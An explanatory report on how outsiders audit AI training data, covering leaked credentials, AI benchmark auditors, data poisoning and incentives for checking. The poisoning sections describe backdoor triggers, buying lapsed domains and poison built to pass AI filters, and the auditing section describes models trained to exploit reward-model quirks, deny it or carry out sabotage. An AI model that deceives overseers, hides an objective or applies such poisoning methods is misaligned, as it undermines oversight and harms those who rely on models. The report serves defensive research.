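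Outsiders can rely on these tools only while somebody maintains them. Have I Been Trained was the best known, but in April 2026 the entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects described the site as under maintenance. In June, ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, still had instructions for running the LAION-5B index on one's own machines, although LAION had withdrawn the dataset in 2023.

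| Tool | What an outsider can search | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| infini-gram | OLMo training data, Dolma, RedPajama, The Pile, C4 | Public service documented in June |
| infini-gram mini | Seven Common Crawl releases, DCLM-baseline, The Pile | Public service and downloads documented in July |
| OLMoTrace | The data behind an OLMo model's answer | Researchers reported a test in May |
| clip-retrieval | Any image collection the user has indexed | Software and instructions online in June |
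| Have I Been Trained | Public image datasets | Under maintenance in April |
| Exposing.ai | Flickr photos in face datasets | Instructions online in June |
| AI Watchdog | Songs in training datasets | Song search released in June |

Some of these entries may be too generous, because a documented service may not be answering queries. The table also shows that few datasets can be searched this way. For most datasets on Hugging Face, an outsider has to download the files and search them without one of these services.

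### Passwords and keys

Software can recognise some private credentials, such as the passwords, keys and tokens that programs use to log in to online services, because many companies issue them in a fixed pattern. Amazon's long-term access keys, for instance, consist of the letters AKIA followed by 16 more characters. A scanner searches for anything that fits such a pattern and then tries it on the service. If the service accepts it, the credential is live, meaning anyone who finds it can use it.

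Security companies originally built these scanners to search program code. Ayrey (2026), in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, reports that his company, Truffle Security, ran one on every public dataset on Hugging Face. The scan covered 187 million files totaling 7.6 petabytes (7,600 terabytes) and found 221,303 different live credentials in 6,003 datasets.

Many of the credentials probably open nothing of value. Of the 8,594 working database logins, a large share seem to belong to tutorials and hobby projects, with names like "test" and "myfirstdatabase". The databases that used MongoDB, a popular system, had a median size of only 2.8 megabytes. The scan also found far more dangerous credentials, including 349 live GitHub tokens, 223 of which allowed full changes to the owner's code. If that code is part of a popular program, an attacker could use the token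 to send malicious software to everyone who installs it. Ayrey also writes that one credential gave access to personal information on about 3.7% of the world's population, or 300 million people, but he has left the details for a later post.

Truffle sells scanners and advertises them on the page with these results, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. It withheld the names of the people and organisations affected, for good reason, but this makes the most striking examples hard for others to check. The total is more trustworthy than most such figures from a vendor, because whether a credential works is a yes-or-no question. Hugging Face worked with Truffle on the findings before publication, and its chief technology officer contributed code to the scanner.

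The total still likely undercounts what the datasets exposed. This kind of scanner misses passwords that people made up, since these have no fixed pattern, and it does not count keys that worked when the dataset came out but whose owners have since cancelled them.

### What had been missing

The datasets were public and the scanner already existed, so it is worth asking why nobody had reported these credentials sooner. Part of the answer is the cost of moving so much data. On a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the download would take

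7.6 × 10^15 bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second ≈ 61 million seconds, or about 700 days

Downloading the data at ten gigabits per second would take 70 days. A company can rent many machines to divide the work, and it can delete each file after scanning it on arrival to save storage. A medium-sized business could therefore do the job, but a student with a laptop could not.

Cost explains why nobody scanned everything, but not why so many individual datasets still contained live credentials. Most datasets are small enough for one person to scan, and TruffleHog, the company's scanner, is open-source, so the people who uploaded or used the 6,003 datasets could have checked their own files. Presumably it did not occur to most of them that a dataset of web pages or chatbot conversations might contain working keys.

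Truffle's earlier search of Common Crawl had given some warning of what it would find on Hugging Face. In early 2025 it reported about 12,000 live keys and passwords in a single release of about 400 terabytes, or 30 per terabyte. The rate on Hugging Face was 29. The close agreement must be partly luck, since Hugging Face hosts a lot of audio and video and Common Crawl is mostly web pages. Still, applying the earlier rate to the 7,600 terabytes of Hugging Face data would have predicted about 228,000 live credentials, within 3% of the number Truffle found more than a year later.

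Researchers may also have been focused on other problems. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *POSITION*, reviewed 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% were about models memorising their training data or about cryptographic protection for users' chats. The review did not count dataset scans separately, so this is only indirect evidence, but it is consistent with the two-year wait for an audit of LAION-400M's captions.

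Scanning all the datasets at once can reveal copies of a leaked key that checking a single dataset would miss. Truffle found a live Amazon key belonging to a Brazilian lending company, which somebody had pasted into a chatbot along with some code. The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats, and from there in about 18 copies.

Testing credentials also differs from searching for a phrase because the auditor has to use somebody else's key to prove that it is live. Truffle says it looked only at general information, such as the size of a database, and opened no files. An individual researcher without a company's lawyers might reasonably hesitate to do even that.

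### AI models as auditors

Searching for a fixed pattern will not reveal a wrong label or documentation that contradicts a dataset's contents. Somebody has to read the files and think about them, and until recently that meant a person. In *DCA-Bench*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do it. They collected 221 faults that users or maintainers had reported on eight dataset platforms, including Hugging Face and Kaggle. In one case, the documentation said a dataset had 194 stories when it had 190. They gave each model the files as they were before the repair and asked it to find what was wrong.

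The best model found 30% of the faults without any hints, and 78% with the most specific hint, which described the fault, named the files involved and gave some of the context. The models could usually recognise a fault once they knew roughly where it was, but they were poor at noticing one unprompted. These results are now mainly of historical interest, since the models included DeepSeek R1 and Llama 3.3, which are several generations old. The test also barely covered the most serious problems, as only ten of the 221 cases involved an ethical or legal risk.

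Newer models do much better, at least when checking test sets. A test set, or benchmark, is a collection of tasks for measuring what a model can do, and faulty tasks make its scores misleading. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchGuard, a system that gives a model all the parts of a task (the instructions, the reference solution, the program that marks the answers and the computing environment) and asks whether they are consistent.

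In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to check, BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's makers then confirmed. In one task, the instructions named one data file and the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions asked for chemical formulas in a standard notation, but the marking program checked for drug names, so a model that followed the instructions would have failed. Tu and colleagues also tested BenchGuard on 50 biology tasks that experts had already reviewed. The experts had made 24 corrections across 17 of the tasks, and five models working together found 20 of these for less than $15 in total.

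In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method on a much larger scale. Their system, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, downloaded 168 benchmarks and examined 34,285 tasks. It flagged 25.7% of the tasks as having a major fault, meaning one serious enough to make the task unsolvable. The share ranged from 13% in mathematics, where most answers are numbers, to 42% in tests of AI safety, where marking is often a matter of judgement.

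When people checked 56 of the major faults by hand, they agreed fully with 73% and at least partly with 91%. If the stricter figure held for the whole collection, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault. But the 56 came from only 12 well-known benchmarks, and with so small a sample, the true rate of full agreement could easily be ten points higher or lower. Before the audit, the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had proposed repairs for 21 faults. Without having seen that list, the system found 14 of them and missed 7.

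Removing the tasks with reported faults raised models' average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and it changed the order of some models. Part of that increase could be artificial, because in this part of the study the system could read records of models attempting the tasks. If it tended to report a fault whenever a model failed, removing those tasks would raise the scores even if nothing was wrong with them. Wang and colleagues tested for this and concluded that failed attempts did not explain the additional faults. In a hand check of 25 reported faults from SWE-bench Verified, 92% were real.

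### From test sets to training data

These audits examined test sets, and training data is harder to audit. An auditor can check whether a benchmark task's instructions lead to the right answer, but a web page in a training set has no right answer to check against. Training sets are also much larger than benchmarks. The training data of OLMo 2 contains about 3.2 billion documents, nearly 100,000 times the total number of tasks that Wang and colleagues examined.

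The cost depends on how carefully the model reads. BenchGuard's five models cost up to 30 cents a task. At that price, auditing OLMo 2's data would cost about $950 million. A single quick reading of all 4.6 trillion tokens would cost $4.6 million at $1 per million tokens, a price chosen for illustration. That is still too much for nearly all outsiders, but they could afford to have a model read a random sample, or documents picked out by a cheaper program.

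False alarms would be a bigger obstacle than the price. If 27% of the major faults reported in the benchmark audit were mistaken, the system wrongly flagged about 7% of all the tasks (0.27 × 25.7%). That is tolerable when about a fifth of the tasks really are faulty. In a training set, the same error rate would produce about 220 million false alarms. If one document in a million contained something seriously wrong (an invented figure), there would be about 3,200 such documents. Even if the model found them all, it would also flag about 70,000 harmless documents for each one. A second model could check the first one's results, but that helps only if the two make different mistakes. Otherwise, an outsider would end up with far more suspected problems than anyone could examine, as has already happened with the software flaws that Mythos Preview found.

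## Can outsiders find data that was poisoned on purpose?

Outsiders can find crude poison in a released dataset if they know what it looks like. But researchers have made poison that an AI model mostly failed to pick out even when given a full description of the attack. There are few documented cases of poison in real training data.

Someone who poisons a dataset wants the poison to stay there until a developer trains a model on it, so they have a reason to make it hard to find. If auditors publish their tools, the attacker can run the same checks first and plant only what passes them. Nobody was trying to hide the problems in the earlier sections from auditors. People had put their résumés online themselves, and the slurs in Tiny Images were in a list that anyone could read.

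An attacker can hide the effect of poisoned text as well as the text itself. The most studied form of poisoning creates a backdoor, where the model behaves normally unless a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal a backdoor because the testers don't know the trigger.

### A few hundred documents

Earlier research on poisoning usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested that assumption. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into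 the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The researchers then tested whether the finished model would write gibberish when given the phrase.

The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was still vulnerable even though it had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of its 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

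This makes poisoned documents harder to find by reading in larger datasets. If a dataset doubles in size, the attacker still needs about 250 documents, but a reader has to go through twice as many documents to have the same chance of seeing a poisoned one. If 250 documents in a billion are poisoned, a random sample of a million has about a 22% chance of containing at least one, by the sampling formula in the previous section (1 − e^(−0.25)). For a 95% chance, the reader would need about 12 million.

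The reader would also have to recognise the poison, and a page that turns into gibberish halfway down could easily pass for a scraping error. Searching for the trigger with a tool like infini-gram would be much quicker, but only the attacker knows which phrase to search for.

The experiment tested only a simple goal, making a model write gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment, they gave a model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. They also tried a more harmful goal, making a model answer dangerous requests when the trigger appeared, by poisoning the fine-tuning data, the smaller set of examples that developers use to adjust a model after its main training. Again the number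 of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

Souly and colleagues argue that publishing results on data poisoning helps defenders more than attackers, because defenders can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison. That is true of a defender who knows roughly what to look for. The UK AI Security Institute notes that almost anyone can put text on the public internet, so defenders have no short list of suspects to start from.

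### Changing what is behind a link

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a dataset is released as a list of URLs, an attacker can also poison it later without changing the list. When a website's owner stops paying for the domain name, anybody can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Everyone who downloads the dataset after that gets the new pictures with the old captions.

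In 2023, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for no more than $60 a year. To test whether that was enough to affect a model, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own private copy and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen picture 60% of the time. They also bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and counted the visitors without serving any pictures. They recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

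Publishing a dataset's web addresses directly helps attackers. To poison a closed dataset, an attacker has to guess which web pages its developers will collect, whereas LAION's list gives every address. Publishing a dataset as a list of addresses also weakens any audit of it, because an attacker can swap the pictures after the auditor has checked them.

Carlini and colleagues recommend checksums as a remedy. The makers of the dataset publish a cryptographic hash of each picture along with its address, and the download program rejects any file that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. Checksums cannot detect poison that was already there when the makers collected the pictures. They also reject many harmless pictures, because websites often resize and re-save their images. Between November 2021 and August 2022, about 183 million of the 408 million pictures in LAION-400M changed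 at least slightly.

Datasets that include the text itself can also be poisoned. Wikipedia periodically releases a copy of all its articles, which many developers use. Volunteers usually reverse a malicious edit within minutes, but if the copy is made before they do, the edit stays in it permanently. Carlini and colleagues suggest holding back recent edits until trusted editors have had time to check them. Outsiders may have a better chance of finding poisoned text here than of finding poisoned pictures, because Wikipedia also publishes the history of every page. Comparing the copy with that history should show which passages volunteers removed soon after the copy was made.

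Carlini and colleagues also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. In CC3M, a set of 3.3 million captioned pictures, they compared pictures with the originals and found one such domain. Its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most altered pictures, and none looked malicious. Nobody had kept the original LAION-400M pictures, so they had to compare embeddings, which might miss a subtle change.

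### Poison that looks harmless

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which the training data, unlike the gibberish documents, would not look odd to someone reading it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model, for example, to be obsessed with cats, and then have it write something unrelated, such as a continuation of a series of numbers. A "student" model trains on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, and it may start an answer with "Purrfect!"

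At first this danger seemed narrow. The effect largely vanished when the teacher and the student came from different model families, so an attacker would have needed to know which model a developer was going to train. The paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) then produced a version that does cross between model families. They took a model with a hidden liking for a person, country or religion, had it write short answers to everyday questions, and deleted every answer that hinted at the liking. The remaining answers were ordinary, such as an explanation that an API is "a software intermediary". Models from several companies still picked up the preference when trained on them.

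The team then tried to clean the data. In the toughest test of the poison, they told the AI model GPT-5.1-mini exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, and asked it to remove suspicious answers. In another test, the same model reworded every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1, after training on the resulting data, named the promoted target when asked for its favourite in some category. Models trained on unpoisoned data almost never named it.

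| Promoted target | Poisoned answers the informed judge removed | Named target, random 10% of data removed | Named target, after the judge | Named target, after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 1.4% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Ronald Reagan | 2.3% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 2.8% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 5.8% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

Each percentage for naming the target rests on about 50 questions, so gaps of a few points mean little. The judge's removals are not especially impressive, since a similar judge without the description flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. The same methods did very well against older kinds of poison. The AI judges removed every poisoned example in five other datasets, including one whose trigger was an odd made-up word. A simpler check for unusual word frequencies succeeded on two of the three datasets where the team tried it.

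However, this result partly reflects how the poisoned data was made. Draganov and colleagues had already used GPT-5.1-mini to remove suspicious answers, so the data given to the judge had, in effect, already passed its check. A real attacker could do the same with any public tool. But GPT-5.1-mini was a small model, and a defender with a much stronger model than the attacker's might catch more. The team did not formally test human readers, though the answers looked harmless to the researchers.

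The attack also needs far more data than the gibberish backdoor. In most of the tests, every answer in the dataset was poisoned, and when the team mixed in clean answers, the effect depended on the share of answers that were poisoned, not the number. Slipping a few hundred pages into Common Crawl would therefore not be enough. The danger is greater when one person supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset, as often happens on Hugging Face. The poison in this attack is invisible, unlike the gibberish, but neither line of research has so far shown poison that is both invisible and rare.

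With only the data, an outsider can still catch careless attackers by reading and filtering, and can use checksums to see whether a file has changed since its release. Knowing who made the data and with which model also helps, though an attacker can lie about that. Beyond these checks, the most promising option may be to train a model on the suspicious dataset. Draganov and colleagues' poison works on many different models, so its effects should also show up in a small, cheap one. When they asked poisoned models about their preferences, an AI judge flagged a problem in every evaluation, compared with 30% for a clean model. An outsider could run this test on a fine-tuning dataset of 52,000 short answers, the size they used, but could not afford it for the trillions of words in a main training run. The test also worked much less well when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

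### Data and model together

In March 2025 Anthropic published a test of how much access investigators need to find something a developer has hidden in a model. The test used a hidden objective rather than poison from an outside attacker, but the investigators faced a similar problem. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the company trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. It taught Claude 52 invented quirks of these programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, and then trained it to deny that it was exploiting them.

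Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed despite a long effort.

This is the best evidence that access to data helps, but it doesn't separate the effect of the data from that of the weights, since the fourth team had neither. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) attributes the successes largely to the data samples. Later evidence suggests that both the data and the weights mattered. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, AI agents played the same game. A single agent won 13% of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42%. The keys to winning were interpretability tools, which examine the activity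 inside a model, and a tool that searches the training data by meaning. These rates may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop them.

The data in the game was also unusually informative. Claude had learned about the quirks from invented documents that described them, so an investigator searching the data could find the secret in plain words. Draganov and colleagues' poisoned answers contain no such description. The game therefore shows that training data can help investigators explain a model's behaviour when the data describes what the model learned, which is an easier case than when an attacker has cleaned the data.

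In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model on Llama 3.3 and released it with its training data. Two prompting methods that sometimes exposed the original model's quirks almost never worked on the copy. In the original game, asking Claude to write the user's next message revealed something about the quirks in 1.2% of attempts, and asking it to complete a text about "the assistant" did so in 11.4%. One pattern of internal activity appeared when the copy exploited a quirk, but Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a new game, so it is unknown whether this pattern would have led a team to the answer. Because the data is now public, outsiders could run the missing comparison by giving one team only the data and another only the weights.

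Investigators can sometimes find hidden behaviour without the training data. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. They had an AI agent investigate each model with 13 sets of tools, none of which included a search of the training data. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue. The agent could make ten guesses per attempt, which made the task easier than these rates suggest.

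The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts when the model had learned the behaviour from documents that described it. The tool did much worse when the model had learned from examples of the behaviour, and worse still when the model had also had the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing. An attacker who wants to avoid discovery would therefore choose examples over descriptions.

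Models that don't conceal their behavior are even easier to catch. In a test of Anthropic's pre-release checks, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported that a person working with an AI agent identified all three models that had learned to sabotage the company and cleared two harmless ones. The three had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, and five models are a small sample.

None of these experiments measures what access to training data adds on its own. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) proposes a systematic way to compare what auditors can do with different resources. It finds that on some tasks, but not others, auditors who see only a model's output can make up for this with more test examples and computing power. But the "data" in its title is the auditor's own test data, and the paper leaves access to training data for future work.

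### Few known cases

Few cases of deliberate poisoning in real training data have been documented, and none of the 14 discoveries in the table of audits was one. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator presented what they describe as a real case in *Poison in the Pipeline* (2025), but they also wrote that well-documented examples were rare.

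The shortage of cases could mean that hardly anyone has tried to poison training data. Attackers have easier ways to misuse a model, such as writing a clever prompt, and someone who plants a page on the web can't be sure that a developer will collect it or that its effect will survive later training. The shortage could also mean that attacks worked and nobody noticed. It doesn't show which explanation is right, because past audits mostly looked for other things and would have missed well-hidden poison anyway. The 250-document result makes the second explanation more plausible, since the poison could be far too rare for a sample to pick up.

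### The xz backdoor

Software provides a well-documented case of someone planting a flaw in public. In March 2024 the engineer Andres Freund noticed that network logins to his Linux machines were using far too much processing power, and that a program for detecting memory errors was producing strange warnings. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced both to xz, a widely used compression package. The backdoor was in the official releases, versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, though he first suspected that someone had tampered with one Linux distributor's copy.

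Delalande (2024), replying on the same mailing list, quotes Freund as saying that the developer who had committed the code was probably involved. Someone else might instead have taken over that developer's computer, but the developer had also spent weeks discussing supposed "fixes" for the problems that the backdoor caused.

Freund found the backdoor within weeks of its release, far sooner than the four-year average for ordinary vulnerabilities, but one case is weak evidence about planted flaws in general. He started investigating because he noticed a delay, not because he was reading the code, and he might never have looked if the backdoor had run a little faster. Because the code was public, he could then work out what was causing the delay and show other people.

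One piece of the backdoor was only in the packaged files that users download, not in the public repository where developers read and discuss the source. Released training data has the same weakness, since outsiders cannot confirm that a model was trained only on the published files.

OLMoTrace lets an outsider start from a model's strange answer, much as Freund started from a slow login. But a well-made backdoor produces no symptom until somebody types the trigger. The search would also find nothing if the poison were the kind Draganov and colleagues made, because the strange answer shares no distinctive words with the data that caused it.

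## Who has a reason to look, and who has a reason not to?

Andres Freund investigated xz because his own machines were misbehaving. People who download a dataset rarely get that kind of warning, so they have to decide to check it without one. The person who checks does all the work, though every other user benefits too.

### Leaving it to the others

Suppose that checking a dataset costs a user *c*, that the check has a chance *q* of finding a serious problem, and that finding it is worth *b* to that user. A user who considers only their own interests will check if

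*q* × *b* > *c*

In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 users, each of whom would gain $50 if a problem in it were found. A check takes $2,000 worth of time and has a 50% chance of finding the problem. Any user who checks can expect to gain only $25 for that $2,000, so nobody does. Yet one check would gain the 1,000 users a total of $25,000 on average, more than 12 times its cost.

Even a much more serious problem might go unchecked. Suppose that a check always succeeds and that the discovery is worth $5,000 to each user. Everyone would now rather spend the $2,000 than have nobody check, but they would still prefer somebody else to do it. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. If the users all reason alike and can't coordinate, each ends up checking with a small probability, at which checking and waiting are equally attractive. A user who checks gains *b* − *c* for certain.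 A user who waits gains *b* unless nobody else checks. These are equal when the chance that nobody else checks is *c*/*b*, or 40%. With *N* users, the chance that nobody checks at all is

P(nobody checks) = (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N* − 1))

The chance that nobody checks is 16% with two users and almost 40% with 1,000. In this model, adding users makes a check less likely, the opposite of what people usually take Linus's law to mean. Real users differ, and one person who enjoys the work can change the outcome.

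A bounty raises the private gain. In the first example, a prize of $4,000 would bring a checker's expected gain to 0.5 × $4,050, or $2,025, which is just enough to cover the cost of the search. But if a second, equally skilled checker joins and the sponsor pays only the first to report, each checker's chance of winning drops to 37.5%. The prize is then worth $1,500 on average, less than the cost of the search, so a sponsor who wants several people to look has to offer more.

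An alternative to a prize is a shared tool that lowers the cost of checking. If a search engine cuts that cost to $20, a person who expects to gain $25 from a check has a reason to do it without a prize. However, 1,000 people who run the same search will miss the same problems. Somebody also has to pay for the tool, and each user has a reason to leave that to others too.

### Who looks, and for what

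People who look for problems in training data usually gain something that other users don't. Researchers made 10 of the 14 discoveries in the earlier table, artists or journalists had a part in three, and a child-protection charity made one. Most of these cases became known through published research, so the count probably overstates the researchers' share.

| Finder | What they gain | What they tend to find | Example |
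|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | Publications | Bias, hateful text, private information | Hong and colleagues on CommonPool |
| Child-protection bodies | Progress in their mission | Known abuse images | The Canadian centre on NudeNet |
| Security companies | Customers | Working passwords and keys | Truffle Security on Hugging Face |
| Journalists | A story | Problems with identifiable victims | Alex Reisner on Books3 |
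| Artists and authors | Attention, or evidence for a claim | Uses of people's work or faces without consent | Adam Harvey on MS-Celeb-1M |
| People who compare models | Trustworthy scores | Leaked test questions | Elie Bakouch on Soofi S |
| Users | A product that works | Whatever gets in their way | Mark Russo on NudeNet |

Academics need new results, which draws them to famous datasets and problems they can count. A second search of the same dataset for the same problem would help estimate how much the first one missed, but it is probably much harder to publish. A security company looks for whatever its product detects. Authors have a strong reason to search for their own books but little reason to search for anything else.

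Chance finders matter more than the table suggests. Both discoveries of child abuse material began with a chance finder, who was Alex Champandard for LAION-5B and Russo for NudeNet.

A rival developer has a motive to expose test questions in another model's training data, because that model's inflated score makes the rival's own score look worse. But the accused developer may search the rival's data in return. This risk is much smaller for a company that keeps its data closed, so open developers may face rivals who can inspect their data without exposing their own.

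Some problems have no obvious group of people to find them. The people whose résumés are in CommonPool would gain most from a search, but they have no reason to suspect that they are in it. Speakers of a small language could easily spot text filed under the wrong language, but few of them download training data. Writers don't notice when a filter drops their pages. Outsiders also have little reason to audit an obscure dataset, even if a few developers rely on it, because the audit wouldn't lead to a good headline or a prominent paper.

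### Credit for data work

Academics who find problems in data gain mostly credit, and AI research has traditionally given more credit for building models than for examining data. In 2021 Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google published interviews with 53 people in India, Africa and the United States who built AI systems for high-stakes fields such as health. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", where a fault in the data caused growing problems later. The study's title quotes the complaint that everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work. The interviewees were insiders whose own products depended on the data, so outsiders presumably have even less reason to examine it.

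Verma and colleagues describe a similar attitude to documentation. Developers who work on several projects at once often treat records of how they collected and processed data as time-consuming and optional. This makes more work for auditors, who have to reconstruct what the developers could have written down.

Credit for auditing datasets has become somewhat easier to get. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, opened a separate track for papers on datasets in 2021 and accepted Birhane and colleagues' audit of LAION's captions in 2023. It had given the LAION-5B paper itself an outstanding paper award in 2022.

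### Paying people to look

Many software companies pay outsiders who report flaws, but fewer do so than is commonly thought. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) counted 590 programmes visible to one researcher's account on HackerOne, a site that passes outsiders' reports to companies. Only 292 paid, and nearly a quarter of the 590 had paused and were not accepting reports.

In Coding Horror's *Given Enough Money, All Bugs Are Shallow*, the programmer Jeff Atwood argues that if OpenSSL could not attract enough expert readers for free, somebody has to pay them. He worries that finders may keep flaws secret while holding out for a better price, that projects without money may get no attention, and that people who barely understand security will submit anything that might earn a fee. The last worry proved justified at curl, whose developers stopped paying bounties in January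 2026 after receiving too many worthless reports written with AI.

In 2021, Twitter offered a bounty for finding bias in its software for cropping pictures. Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image-cropping algorithm* (2021) recounts that Colin Madland, a PhD student, had happened to notice that the software favoured his white face over a Black colleague's. Twitter confirmed the bias and began to phase the software out. It then published the code and, according to Twitter's *Algorithmic bias bounty challenge* (2021), gave outsiders about a week to report other harms.

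Five entries in Twitter's contest shared $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021). The winner received $3,500 for showing that the software preferred slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces. Another entrant found that it almost never picked out people with white hair in group photographs, and a third found that it treated memes in Arabic script differently from English ones. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the contest, said the hardest part was writing a scoring guide, because researchers had described kinds of bias in detail but had rarely put a value on particular harms.

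Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* reports that Twitter's staff traced many of the biases to the training data, which were openly available recordings of where people look in pictures. If they were right, the contest exposed problems in public data without anyone having to inspect the data. The prizes gave contestants a reason to look for biases, but nobody had promised to fix them, and Twitter said that it had not held the contest to identify changes to its product.

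*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest to find flaws in OLMo, a model whose training data, unlike that of most models, is public. At the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, 495 participants submitted 200 reports over two days and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. A successful report had to show that the model did not behave as documented. Entrants could have searched the training data, but most tried to get harmful answers past the model's safety filter, which is what hackers at such an event know how to do.

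Judging the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare each one to a small scientific paper that needed its own peer review. The judges sent most reports back at the first stage because they wanted evidence of systematic failure, not one bad answer. To keep people interested, they added a $50 prize for a single striking example alongside the $500 prize for a systematic flaw. Entrants then submitted so many similar tricks for evading the filter that the judges stopped paying $50 for them after the first day. One security engineer, frustrated at first, learned to build a proper case and earned $2,350, nearly a third of all the prize money paid.

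The organisers of a dataset bounty would have to decide what to pay for. If they paid for each bad item, somebody could run a hate-speech detector over LAION's captions and submit a million of them. If they paid only for systematic problems, they would need experts to judge every entry. A bounty would work best for faults that can be checked clearly, such as a working password or a leaked exam question. It could hardly cover abuse images, since it would encourage people to search for material they cannot lawfully possess. If the data came from the open web, someone could plant a fault and then claim the reward for finding it.

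Other groups have continued with bias bounties. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, planned a series of ten, with $10,000 in prizes for the first. That contest again focused on a model's answers, and entrants had to predict which prompts would produce false or biased ones. Bias Buccaneers' work was slightly more relevant to datasets. According to OECD OPSI, a public-sector innovation body, the group worked with AVID, which is building a public database of flaws in both models and datasets. Such a database could eventually give auditors something like the catalogue of vulnerabilities that exists for software.

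### What puts people off

Criminal law stops most people from looking for abuse images. The obstacles to looking for other problems are milder, but they still make checking harder.

Terms of use are a common obstacle to outside research on closed models. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, warn that companies' terms may forbid "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and that a broad reading of these clauses can deter research. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, accuse AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. Releasing the data removes much of this problem, because auditors can study a downloaded copy without an account that a company could close.

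Researchers may also fear a lawsuit. In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges over good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but that policy does not stop companies from suing. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research." Some companies made promises of their own, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* pointed out that Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

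Reporting a problem can be hard too. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 channels for reporting AI flaws and found that many researchers didn't know the channels existed. Only three allowed anonymous reports. By their count, only one gave guidance on CSAM, even though sending evidence of it through an ordinary form may be illegal. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

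Copying makes this worse for datasets. For example, anyone who wants the Brazilian lending company's leaked key removed from every copy of the chat collection may have to contact a different owner for each one.

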